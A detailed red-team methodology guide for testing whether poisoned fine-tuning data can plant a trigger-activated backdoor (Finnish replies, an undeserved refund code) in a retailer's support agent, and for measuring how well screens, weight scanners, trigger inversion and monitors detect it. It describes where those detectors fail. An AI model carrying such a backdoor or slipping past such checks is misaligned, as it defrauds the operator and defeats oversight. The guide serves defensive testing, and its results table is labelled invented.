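The retailer's scope statement calls for a refund command with a harmless test code, but it is sensible to start with a simpler behaviour, a change of reply language. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because a program can score it without human judgement. They also wanted a measure that doesn't rise merely because a model is more capable, as harmfulness scores can. The language should be one that the base model writes well and the retailer's customers hardly ever use, perhaps Finnish.

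The retailer learns more if the Finnish replies get through its intake than if they are caught. A filter that removes them may still miss a reply in fluent English that grants an undeserved refund, so a catch is weak evidence that the intake works. But if Finnish replies reach the training set of an English-speaking help desk, the retailer has learned that its intake checks very little.

A harmful behaviour may be easier or harder to learn than a harmless one. Fraud might be harder because the base model's safety training could resist it, and the retailer's own 30,000 conversations contain many correct refund decisions that contradict it. It might be easier because the agent already issues refunds all day, but does not routinely reply in Finnish. A refund command is also only one line in a long conversation, whereas a switch to Finnish changes every word of a reply. In *PoisonForge*, attack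 success fell from about 34% to 11% when the target texts grew from 100 words to 1,000. The researchers think the longer texts diluted the attacker's content.

After the Finnish runs, the testers should therefore repeat at least one dose with the refund code. This is closer to the harm that worries the retailer, although a refund with a meaningless test code still isn't fraud. Nobody should estimate a fraud rate from the Finnish results.

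### Clean runs, doses and seeds

Each run with altered conversations needs a matched clean run, which uses the original conversations and keeps everything else the same. Without the clean run, a tester could mistake the effects of fine-tuning for damage from the poison. Souly and colleagues gave 100 easy science questions to three versions of a Llama model. The original got 95% right, a version fine-tuned on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, got 75%, and a version fine-tuned without any poison got only 50%. Fine-tuning on free-form answers had apparently made it harder for the models to reply with the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

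The testers should also try the trigger on the clean model. In the comment study, models that had never trained on the planted comments already preferred the attacker's company 51% to 57% of the time, so a score of 60% in a poisoned model would have been weak evidence that the poisoning worked. A clean model should almost never switch into Finnish, but checking takes very little effort.

Five doses would suit the retailer:

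- **0 altered conversations**, the matched clean run.
- **20**, which the testers expect to fail. If it succeeds, they should first suspect the scoring, for example a program that counts Finnish surnames as Finnish replies. The result could also be real. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, five poisoned samples gave 58% attack success on one model.
- **100**, which a single freelancer at supplier A could write.
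- **200**, the limit in the scope statement.
- **1,000**, which would be enough if the share of poisoned data is what matters. This exceeds the agreed limit, so the parties have to amend the scope statement first.

If an attack fails at one very large dose, it could still work at smaller ones, so it isn't safe to save effort by testing only the large dose. Clarke and colleagues kept a training set at 30,000 lists of numbers and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German replies peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all of them were.

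The testers should run every dose with at least three seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data and the starting values of any added weights. In this trial it should also determine which conversations the testers alter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* varied all of these together and found that luck mattered most near the threshold. Over three runs, attack success averaged 79% with 21 poisoned samples, 69% with 22, and 92% with 23. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 22 points with 22 samples and 2 points with 23. The study's first sweep used one seed per dose, and attack success jumped from 2% at 10 samples to 100% at 25, which made the threshold look much sharper than it was.

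Five doses with three seeds each make 15 training runs. Repeating the dose of 200 with the refund code adds only three more, because the clean models can serve as the comparison for both behaviours.

### Scoring without knowing which model is which

One person gives each finished model a random label and keeps the key. Everyone who runs or scores the tests sees only the labels. A program can detect Finnish, but people still make decisions that could bias the result, such as whether to repeat a crashed run or count a reply with one Finnish sentence. The parties should write down the rules for such cases before the first run.

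A conspicuous behaviour makes this harder, because anyone who reads a few Finnish replies will guess what the model is. The staff who judge whether the agent handled ordinary customers well should therefore see only conversations without the trigger. The person who holds the key opens it after all the scores are final.

### The results table

The results table needs four measures for every model. Attack success, clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy all depend here on whether the agent replies in Finnish. Task success is the share of ordinary service tasks, such as finding an order, that the agent completes correctly.

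Near-trigger accuracy depends heavily on which wrong cues the testers choose. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the trigger was a citation of one numbered internet standard. At the highest dose, citations of other standards in the same series set off the backdoor 96% of the time, while similar citations of other organisations' standards did so 17% of the time. Near-trigger accuracy would have been 4% with the first set of cues and 83% with the second. The testers should choose several kinds of wrong cue in advance and report each kind separately if the results differ.

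Each figure also needs an interval, the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. The usual textbook formula adds and subtracts about two standard errors, where the standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] for a share *p* of *n* trials. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula works badly for small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. When every trial has the same outcome, the formula gives a margin of zero. Boisvert and colleagues report one attack success rate as 100.00 ± 0.00, although even 345 successes in a row would be consistent with a true rate of about 99%.

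Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistics software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also ranks the Wilson interval among the best methods for yes-or-no scores.

The results below are invented. The first three measures use 300 conversations each, and the last uses 1,000 service tasks. Brackets show 95% Wilson intervals, or a one-sided 95% bound where the count was zero or equal to the total.

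| Training run | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Near-trigger accuracy | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered conversations, seed 1 | 0% (under 1%) | 100% (over 99%) | 100% (over 99%) | 90.3% (88.3–92.0%) |
| 200 altered, seed 1 | 96% (93.1–97.7%) | 100% (over 99%) | 97% (94.4–98.4%) | 89.8% (87.8–91.5%) |
| 200 altered, seed 2 | 91% (87.2–93.7%) | 100% (over 99%) | 98% (95.7–99.1%) | 90.5% (88.5–92.2%) |
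| 200 altered, seed 3 | 4% (2.3–6.9%) | 100% (over 99%) | 100% (over 99%) | 90.1% (88.1–91.8%) |

The last column shows a weakness in the scope statement, which requires task success within one point of the clean model. With 1,000 tasks per model, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 2.6 points either way, which is too wide to check a one-point requirement. With 10,000 tasks the margin would be 0.8 points, and comparing the models task by task usually narrows it further. A retailer that can't run that many tasks should loosen the requirement before the trial starts.

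### What 300 conversations can establish

If the true rate of Finnish replies without the trigger were *p*, the chance of seeing none in 300 conversations would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut known as the rule of three, gives the same answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to medical researchers who see no side effects in more than 30 patients. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, point out that an equally simple expression, 1 − α^(1/*n*), gives the upper bound for any level of confidence, where α is the accepted chance of error. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01, and 300 trials without an event give a bound of 1.5%.

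The retailer asked for clean accuracy of at least 99%, so 300 conversations are just enough if none of them produces a stray Finnish reply. One stray reply would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To allow for one stray reply and still show a rate below 1%, the testers need about 475 conversations.

Suppose instead that the trigger also produced nothing in 300 conversations. That model's true attack success rate would then be below about 1%. At 1%, a fraudster would need 230 chats for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 22 at the retailer's threshold of 10%.

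These bounds assume that the 300 conversations are independent. If the testers write 30 scenarios and rephrase each ten times, the rephrasings of a given scenario may well all succeed or fail together. In the worst case the testers effectively have 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. A count of zero also depends on how reliably the testers detect the behavior. The review guidance tells researchers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were, and testers should ask the same about their logs, ideally by entering a Finnish reply by hand and checking that it is counted.

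### Why the training run often counts, and not the prompt

Across the three runs with 200 altered conversations, the models switched to Finnish in 573 of 900 conversations (63.7%, interval 60.5% to 66.7%). Despite its narrow interval, this pooled rate describes none of the three models, because two nearly always switch when the trigger is present and one almost never does.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering students, calls this mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as if they were independent. Its example is a network simulation that tracks a million data packets in one run, which gives the researcher one experimental unit observed a million times. The guide advises reducing each run to one number and doing the statistics on those numbers.

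The retailer wants to know what would happen the next time it trains an agent on a poisoned delivery, so each training run is one trial. The conversation would be the right unit for learning how one particular agent behaves, and 300 conversations with that agent would answer that question, but no test model will ever serve customers. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) also counts by training run, and treats saved checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run.

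Differences between training runs can easily exceed the usual reported error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining one recipe while changing only the seed. The scores varied between runs roughly twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest. The gap was wider in the backdoor study with 22 poisoned samples. Testing each model on 60 prompts with the trigger would alone give a standard error of about 6 points, but the runs varied by 22 points.

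Published margins of error often leave out the variation between training runs. Boisvert and colleagues report a task success rate of 35.4% for one poisoned agent, plus or minus 2.57 points. That margin is exactly the textbook standard error for 345 independent attempts, or 115 tasks tried three times, so it doesn't account for how much another training run might differ.

Suppose all three runs had passed the 10% threshold. If the attack works in a share *p* of training runs, the chance of three successes in three is *p*³, which equals 5% when *p* is 36.8%. Three successes in three therefore support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the attack works in more than about 37% of runs. Likewise, three failures in three would support, with the same confidence, only the claim that it works in fewer than about 63% of runs.

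| Training runs | If all succeed, the attack works in at least | If none succeeds, the attack works in at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% of runs | 63% of runs |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |

For two successes in three, as in the invented results, the lower bound is about 13.5%.

Three successes are still enough for most decisions. An attack that works in a third of training runs is a serious problem for the retailer, which hardly needs 26 more runs to learn whether the true figure is 90%. The bounds also leave out evidence from outside the trial. Published experiments suggest that luck matters little when attack success is close to 100% in every run, so three out of three is probably stronger evidence than the 37% bound implies.

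Three failures are much less useful, because the attack could still work in more than half of all runs. More failed runs would lower the plausible rate, but they wouldn't fix the bigger problem that the testers tried only one trigger and one set of altered conversations. When Boisvert and colleagues changed only the kind of trigger in their web experiment, attack success at the same dose went from 8.4% to 98.2%. A real attacker might choose better than the testers did, or get lucky. A failed trial therefore shows the retailer only that this attempt failed at these doses, not that its pipeline is safe.

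### Cheaper substitutes and their errors

Eighteen full training runs may cost more than the retailer wants to spend. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers give up when they replace an ideal experiment with a cheaper one. It warns that small-scale experiments alone can't establish whether their results hold at full scale. Finding out requires at least some full-scale runs.

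The most common way to reduce the compute needed is to use a smaller model. For ordinary data this often works. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the choice of training data generally affects small and large models in similar ways, even when their compute differs by a factor of 175, though much smaller models were poor predictors in some settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found weaker agreement. At standard learning rates, small and large models' rankings of datasets had a rank correlation below 0.75 (1 would be perfect agreement). Agreement improved when the small models were trained at very low learning rates. That fix could be counterproductive in a poisoning trial, because a lower learning rate raises the number of poisoned samples needed.

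Tests of poisoned data on small models have both understated and overstated the risk. The five samples that gave 58% attack success on a 7-billion-parameter model gave 0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, so a test on the small one would have made the attack look harmless. In the comment study, however, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference after clean fine-tuning, far more than the largest models did. A retailer that used a small model throughout could therefore underestimate how easily its agent learns a behaviour and overestimate how long the behaviour lasts, and no single correction factor would fix both errors.

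Testers can also keep the full-size model and shorten the training, but this is hard to do without changing the experiment. If they stop a tenth of the way through the data, the model has trained on only about 20 of the 200 altered conversations. If they keep all 200 and cut the training set to 4,000 conversations, the altered share rises from 0.5% to 5%. The loss of clean conversations could also hide a backdoor, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues. König and colleagues add that some behaviours emerge only above a certain scale, so smaller experiments cannot reveal them.

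Briefly training the current agent on altered conversations avoids a full run, but it too can understate or overstate the risk. Souly and colleagues found that 20 poisoned samples could plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, after the model had trained on clean data. They had no good explanation for the difference. König and colleagues report that short fine-tuning tests in privacy research overestimate how much a model would leak after seeing data once in pretraining, because the tests usually repeat the same data several times.

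The team could also save training runs by planting several behaviours in one model, each with its own trigger. Clarke and colleagues taught one model five backdoors at once, each linking a different name to a different language. But the behaviours might interfere with one another, a problem that König and colleagues consider characteristic of experiments that test several things in one run. All five would also share one seed, so they would still count as one training run for the retailer's question.

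A reasonable compromise is to use small models to debug the scoring and roughly estimate the dose. The retailer can then pay for six runs of its real pipeline, three clean and three with 200 altered conversations. If the results differ from those of the small models, the retailer should rely on the full runs.

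## How hard poisoning is to detect

The pipeline trial tests whether altered conversations can change the retailer's agent. Whether the retailer's staff would find those conversations depends largely on what they can examine. A company that downloads a finished model has only the model. The retailer has its fine-tuned model and the data used to fine-tune it, but none of the data used to train the base model. Some defenders also have a trusted clean reference, meaning data or a model they have good reason to believe nobody has tampered with.

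| The defender has | Main methods | Usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The data | People read a sample; software screens every item | A poisoned sample can look like ordinary work |
| The model | Statistics on the weights; trigger inversion, a search for an input that sets off hidden behaviour | The search needs example models or a good guess about the trigger's form |
| Both | Measuring how the model represents each sample, or how much each sample changed it | The poison has to differ from the rest of the data in a consistent way |
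| A clean reference as well | Comparing the suspect data or model with the reference | The reference has to resemble the client's own work |

Anyone who runs a model can also monitor it in use.

### Reading a sample by hand

Suppose 100 of supplier A's 10,000 conversations are poisoned and a reviewer reads 500 at random. The chance that none of the 500 is poisoned is about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. A reviewer who always recognises a poisoned conversation would therefore have about a 99% chance of finding at least one.

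Few reviewers are that good. An undeserved refund looks normal to anyone who doesn't check the order against the refund policy. If a reviewer reads a share *s* of the delivery and recognises a share *r* of the poisoned conversations in it, the chance of finding at least one of *k* is roughly

1 − (1 − *rs*)^*k*

A reviewer who recognizes one in twenty of the poisoned conversations they read (*r* = 1/20) has only a 22% chance of catching at least one after reading 500 conversations. Reaching 95% takes about 5,900 conversations, compared with 295 for a reviewer who never misses.

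One find may not be enough, because a single undeserved refund looks like a tired writer's mistake. If it takes three finds to make anyone suspicious, the perfect reviewer has an 88% chance of reaching three after reading 500 conversations, and the other reviewer has a 0.2% chance. The recognition rate therefore matters at least as much as the number of conversations read. Most clients don't know theirs, but a red team can measure it.

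### Screening every item with software

Software can scan all 10,000 conversations. The usual tool is a screening model, a language model trained to flag harmful text. Boisvert and colleagues tested four screening models on their poisoned agent recordings. Each cell below gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

| Screening model | Shop, recordings altered directly | Web, recordings altered directly | Shop, hostile tool | Web, hostile page |
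|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

None of the four screens caught more than 7.8% of the directly altered samples. Boisvert and colleagues think this is because the screens judge inputs and outputs in isolation, while whether an action such as sending data to a server is malicious usually depends on context. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop recordings because they contained addresses and card numbers, which are normal in shop conversations.

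AprielGuard's 69.3% is the only good result. The recordings in that test contained the hostile web pages' instructions, which presumably gave AprielGuard something to recognise. Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian caught nothing in the same test. Boisvert and colleagues believe the hidden instructions manipulated the screening models too.

Even screening with AprielGuard might not have protected the developer. Boisvert and colleagues calculate that 372 of the 1,242 poisoned samples would remain, although a catch rate of 69.3% implies about 381. Both figures are above 225, the fewest poisoned samples that had any effect in their web experiment.

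### What a flag is worth when poison is rare

The retailer would have to do something about every flagged conversation, so it needs to know what share of them would be poisoned. If a share *π* of the data is poisoned, and the screen has a true positive rate *t* and a false positive rate *f*, that share is

*πt* / [*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

For supplier A's delivery, *π* is 1%. With GPT-OSS-Safeguard's rates on the directly altered shop recordings, the screen would flag about 8 of the 100 poisoned conversations and 5,128 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 0.15% of the flagged conversations would be poisoned, compared with 1% of the whole delivery. Reading the flagged conversations at three minutes each would take about 257 hours, and a random sample of the same size would contain about 51 poisoned ones. Boisvert and colleagues scored the screens strictly, giving no credit when one flagged the wrong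 turn of a poisoned conversation.

If AprielGuard's rates on the hostile web pages applied instead, the screen would flag 69 poisoned conversations and almost no clean ones. The retailer can't tell in advance which rates will apply, but it can easily measure the false positive rate by screening its own help-desk conversations, most of which are presumably clean. Even a false positive rate of 1% would produce 99 false alarms in supplier A's delivery.

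### Screens built for one kind of data

A screen designed for a particular kind of data should work better than a general one. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a model that writes hardware designs. One part scores the wording of each request for signs of a trigger. The other turns each design into a graph of how signals flow through the circuit and passes it to a classifier trained on sabotaged designs.

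Filtering the training data this way barely helped. Attack success fell from 94% to 91% in one model and from 96% to 94% in the other. These figures don't show whether the filter missed most of the poisoned samples or removed most and still left enough to plant the backdoor. An assessor should therefore ask for the filter's true positive rate as well as the attack success rate after filtering. When Rezakhani and colleagues also reworded users' requests before passing them to the model, attack success fell to 33% and 37%, but rewording disrupts a trigger without revealing that one exists.

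*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for known unsafe patterns. The poisoned samples paired an ordinary description of a programming task with working but vulnerable code. Semgrep missed some of these samples and flagged some safe code. Even a correct alarm doesn't show that anyone intended harm, because programmers also write vulnerable code by accident.

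*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Using the trained model to search the data

A defender who has both the data and the model can look for samples that the model represents unusually. One method, spectral signatures, runs every training sample through the trained model and records the model's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers. The defender subtracts the average from each list and finds the direction in which the samples vary most. Each sample's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction, and the samples with the highest scores are suspected of being poisoned. This works if the poisoned samples share something, such as a trigger, that shifts their representations in the same direction.

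Activation clustering compresses the activations from the model's last hidden layer and uses them to sort the samples into two groups, in the hope that one group will be the poisoned samples. But it also splits clean data into two groups, so somebody still has to examine the groups.

Improta tested both methods on three small code-writing models, and neither could separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones. The attack used no trigger, so the poisoned samples had no common cue in their inputs. Earlier researchers had moderate success with these methods on code models when the attack used a trigger. Improta's result is therefore a warning about slanted data in general, but weaker evidence about the refund backdoor, which has a trigger.

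Influence analysis asks how much each training sample changed the model. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, used it on models that summarise documents. Their attacker had altered the reference summaries to make the model's output more negative, toxic, inaccurate or biased. The influence of training sample *i* on the model's error on a trusted example *t* is approximately

−*g*ₜᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

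Each *g* is a gradient, which describes how a small change in the weights would change the error on that example, and *H* describes how those gradients change. Computing *H* exactly is impractical for a language model, so Thota and Nilizadeh used an approximation that took under an hour on one graphics processor for a model with 400 million parameters. They averaged each sample's influence over 1,000 clean documents, then checked the most influential samples for the kinds of damage they expected, such as a cheerful article with a gloomy summary.

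Between 85% and 92% of the flagged samples were poisoned. This is much better than the general screens, but it depends on how common the poison was, and in these experiments it made up at least 2.5% of the data. If the method is 90% precise when a tenth of the samples are poisoned, a flag raises the odds of poison from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. In supplier A's delivery the odds start at 1:99, so the same factor gives 81:99, and only 45% of the flagged conversations would be poisoned. The list would still be very useful, but the retailer would need its own check for undeserved refunds, and nobody has shown that influence scores work as well for a customer-service agent.

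### Hidden test models in the TrojAI programme

Defenders who have only the model can draw on TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme described in a final report by Reese and colleagues. The programme, which began in 2020, focused on finished models because organisations often acquire a model without seeing its training data. It only briefly explored how to find poisoned samples in a dataset, so its scores are little help in judging whether the retailer would find altered conversations.

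The organisers trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. They published some as practice material and kept the rest secret. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran these on the secret models without an internet connection. The organisers wanted to measure automatic tools, and teams with access to the test models could have solved the problem by hand.

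Teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours, so they could learn about the test models by trial and error. The organisers kept another set of models in reserve to check for this.

The main metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

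### Statistics on the weights

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for traces of a backdoor without running the model. A typical detector calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values, and may also calculate singular values, which summarise the structure of a table of weights. A classifier then learns from example models which patterns go with a backdoor. Once trained, such a detector can be fast. One team's took about ten minutes to check all the models in a malware-detection round.

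Reese and colleagues report AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for this approach in five of seven rounds. In the other two, on object detection and malware detection, it scored 0.75 and 0.72. A simpler version, which only looks for a straight dividing line between clean and backdoored weights, scored 0.52 in the object-detection round, about as good as guessing.

The method gets worse as models grow, apparently because a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. It also needs clean and backdoored models to train on, and the retailer would have six from its pipeline trial. One TrojAI experiment reached an AUC above 0.95 with 20 example models, but those were tiny image classifiers. A detector trained on the retailer's six might recognise only the red team's own backdoor.

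### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, the defender starts with ordinary pictures and a suspected target label, such as "speed limit". An optimiser adjusts a small patch on the pictures until the model classifies them all as speed limit signs. If a small patch does this unusually well, it may be the trigger.

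Text is harder to search because words can't change by tiny amounts. PICCOLO, a detector from the programme, replaces the unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Those probabilities can change gradually, and the ones that rise suggest which words belong to the trigger. PICCOLO scored about 0.9 on 3,839 language models built for narrow tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

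For large language models, the most successful detector, BAIT, looked for the planted output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger tends to predict the rest of that sentence with unusual confidence when given its first word, even if the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries each word in the vocabulary as an opening and checks whether the model continues with that level of confidence. It averaged 0.98 in its developers' tests, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods.

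| Task of the models | Weight statistics | Best trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Steering through a simple game | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Steering through a randomised version of it | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| General language modelling (12 hidden models) | none listed | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion usually assumes that the trigger is small and always the same. It can also take a lot of computing. Some older scanners averaged 50 hours per object-detection model in a round that allowed ten minutes. Researchers in the programme also designed backdoors that evaded this kind of search.

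A scanner that uses BAIT's approach might find the red team's harmless reason code quite easily, because the code is a fixed string that appears nowhere else. A criminal's backdoor could be harder to find, because it would produce an ordinary refund command, which a clean agent also produces. If a scanner finds the test backdoor, the retailer shouldn't assume that it would find the criminal's.

### When good detectors fail

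Many TrojAI detectors did well only on models like the ones their developers had practised with. The organisers took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran each on the other rounds' models. One team's detector did well in its own round and poorly in both of the others. Another team submitted three consecutive detectors that did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. Some teams' later detectors generalised better, but Reese and colleagues still list overfitting as a constant problem. They also found that detectors were very sensitive to ordinary training choices, such as the learning rate. A client should therefore ask a vendor for results on models the vendor had never seen, trained the way the client trains its own.

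Backdoors that work only some of the time can be harder to find. The official rounds used strong backdoors, and in the round on general language models, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later assembled 12 models whose triggers all fell below that level and tested four detectors that had earned perfect scores. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weak backdoors lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05, so they aren't always much harder to find. Weak backdoors matter to the retailer because a fraudster can profit from a trigger that works 10% of the time.

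Detectors also flagged models that nobody had attacked. A model can learn a false shortcut from ordinary data, for instance that a picture with grass in it probably shows a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidents "natural" trojans, and an attacker who discovers one can use it much like a planted trigger. The retailer's agent might have learned to grant a refund whenever a customer mentions a lawyer, because the help desk always did. A detector that flagged this would have found a real weakness, but not one that supplier A planted. Before accusing anyone, the retailer should check whether the behaviour also appears in an agent trained without supplier A's data.

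Outside the TrojAI programme, far fewer than half of all models have backdoors, so false alarms matter more. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 10% of clean ones, 90% of its alarms would be correct in a TrojAI round, where half the models have backdoors. If only one model in a hundred had a backdoor, about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

### The verdict on large language models

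Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They judge traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. This is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores in the programme's own language-model round.

The perfect scores came from an easy version of the problem, in which each backdoor used a fixed phrase to produce a fixed response and nearly always worked. The sample was also tiny, with only 12 hidden models. If six of them were clean and a detector flagged none of those, its false positive rate could still be as high as 39%, by the same calculation that gave bounds for the pipeline trial. The verdict covers a much wider range of attacks and models. Reese and colleagues list frontier models and AI agents among the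 areas that the programme didn't properly cover, so for those the verdict is informed judgement rather than measurement. It seems that existing scanners can catch simple backdoors in small language models, but that a clean scan of a large one is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

Thota and Nilizadeh report 100% true positives and no false positives for another kind of model-only test. They changed documents slightly without altering their meaning and measured how often the summary then dropped the document's opening point. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to such changes as clean ones. But the poisoned models misbehaved on ordinary documents, with no secret trigger for the test to find. The test also applies only to summaries.

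### What a clean reference adds

A trusted reference model lets the defender subtract everything it shares with the suspect model. Reese and colleagues report that detection was much easier when all the models in a round came from one known starting model, because a detector could look at just the changes. With the simple dividing-line method, subtracting a reference raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models. In one object-detection round it raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96, but in a later, harder round the detector did little better than guessing, with or without a reference.

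Reference data also helps, but with diminishing returns. One TrojAI team built a filter that detects pictures containing a trigger by comparing the model's response to each picture with its responses to known pictures. The filter was 81% accurate with one reference picture, 87% with 10 and 90% with 300.

The base model the retailer downloaded is a good reference for finding what fine-tuning changed. It would not help find a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both models would contain the backdoor and subtracting one from the other would cancel it out. Comparing a suspect agent's answers with a clean one's is less useful, because the two behave alike until someone types the trigger.

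### Watching the model in use

A runtime monitor doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, since the attacker will eventually supply it. Boisvert and colleagues tested two monitors that read an agent's inputs and actions as it worked. In the simulated shop, agents trained on recordings from a hostile tool leaked data in 100% of tests, with or without either monitor. In the web tests, one monitor lowered attack success from 92% to 85%, and the other made no real difference.

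They also tested *Watch the Weights*, a method that uses a clean reference. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights, then measures how strongly each new task activates them. Clean tasks establish the normal range, and the method flags anything outside it. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of clean customer-service tasks and 100% of clean web tasks, so it could not distinguish attacks from clean tasks on the web.

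Boisvert and colleagues blame the reference data. The normal range for customer service came mostly from general examples of tool use, so the airline-booking test tasks looked abnormal. That may not be the whole explanation, because the normal range for the web tasks came from 10,000 recordings made on the same simulated websites, and the method still flagged every clean task. Calibrating the method on the retailer's own conversations might therefore not be enough to make it usable.

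Another kind of monitor reads the model's internal activity. TrojAI evaluators trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise when a language model was about to produce planted text. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the planted text always came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The evaluators needed examples containing the trigger to train each probe, so this method can't discover an unknown backdoor, but it could help a client that already knows the trigger find out who is using it.

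### A blind exercise for the client's defenders

The retailer can't learn from published scores how well its own reviewers and tools would detect poisoning. The red team can measure this by testing them on data it has poisoned and checking the results against the register of altered conversations.

The exercise should begin with an unannounced test, which has to come before any announced search. The informed group arranges for an altered copy of a delivery to arrive in a quarantined area, looking like any other delivery. Staff carry out their usual checks until the planned release date, and the red team records whether anyone files a written concern, as the scope statement requires.

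The red team then tells the defenders about the exercise and gives them six past deliveries, three of which contain 100 altered conversations each. The scope statement allows only 200 altered conversations, all in one delivery, so the parties have to amend it. The defenders get a fixed budget, perhaps 40 hours of staff time. They name the three deliveries they think are altered, list the suspicious conversations and write down their reasons. The exercise needs the clean deliveries because a team that distrusts everything would otherwise get full marks.

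Six deliveries are too few to show anything but a strong result. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six, so a team that guesses will pick the right three 5% of the time. It will get at least two right half the time, so two out of three is no evidence of skill.

Poisoned conversations shouldn't be identifiable by incidental signs of editing. If the testers use a different kind of apostrophe from supplier A's staff, a filter could find every altered conversation without detecting any poison. The testers should therefore make harmless edits to a similar number of other conversations, spread over all six deliveries. A defender who flags those as often as the poisoned ones has detected the editing rather than the poison. The TrojAI evaluators took a similar precaution by putting part of the trigger into some of the clean inputs for their probes. Without this precaution, the probes did well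 even on the model's raw input, probably because they were only detecting the trigger's last word.

After the defenders hand in their answers, they can move on to the models. The pipeline trial has already produced three clean agents and three trained with 200 altered conversations, so the red team can hand these over under random labels without training any more. Next, the defenders get the data used to train each agent, and finally they are told that one particular agent is clean. They submit an answer at each stage before seeing more evidence. This shows the retailer how much each kind of access helps with detection, which may help it decide what to demand from suppliers. Knowing that one agent is clean makes guessing easier, so the accuracy expected from chance has to be calculated separately for the last answer.

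At each step, the red team should record what the software flagged before analysts review the alarms. If the tools produce 5,000 alarms and a talented analyst picks the right one, the result tells the retailer more about the analyst than about the tools. The red team should write new altered conversations each time the exercise is repeated, because defenders can overfit to a test, as the TrojAI detectors did.

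### A scale for reporting the result

The red team can use five grades of detection, because "detected" could mean that a reviewer raised the alarm during routine work or that an analyst found the poison after a month of hints.

| Grade | What the defenders did |
|---|---|
| Routine | Raised a written concern during normal work, before release and without a warning |
| Prompted | Found the poison after a warning, using the access and tools they normally have |
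| Assisted | Found it only with something they normally lack, such as a clean reference model |
| Confirmed | Recognised it only after the testers gave them the trigger or an altered conversation |
| Missed | Couldn't tell altered from clean even then |

"Confirmed" should be a separate grade because, in practice, warnings often come from outside. If supplier A reports that an intruder edited some conversations and sends one of them, the retailer needs to be able to find the other edited conversations.

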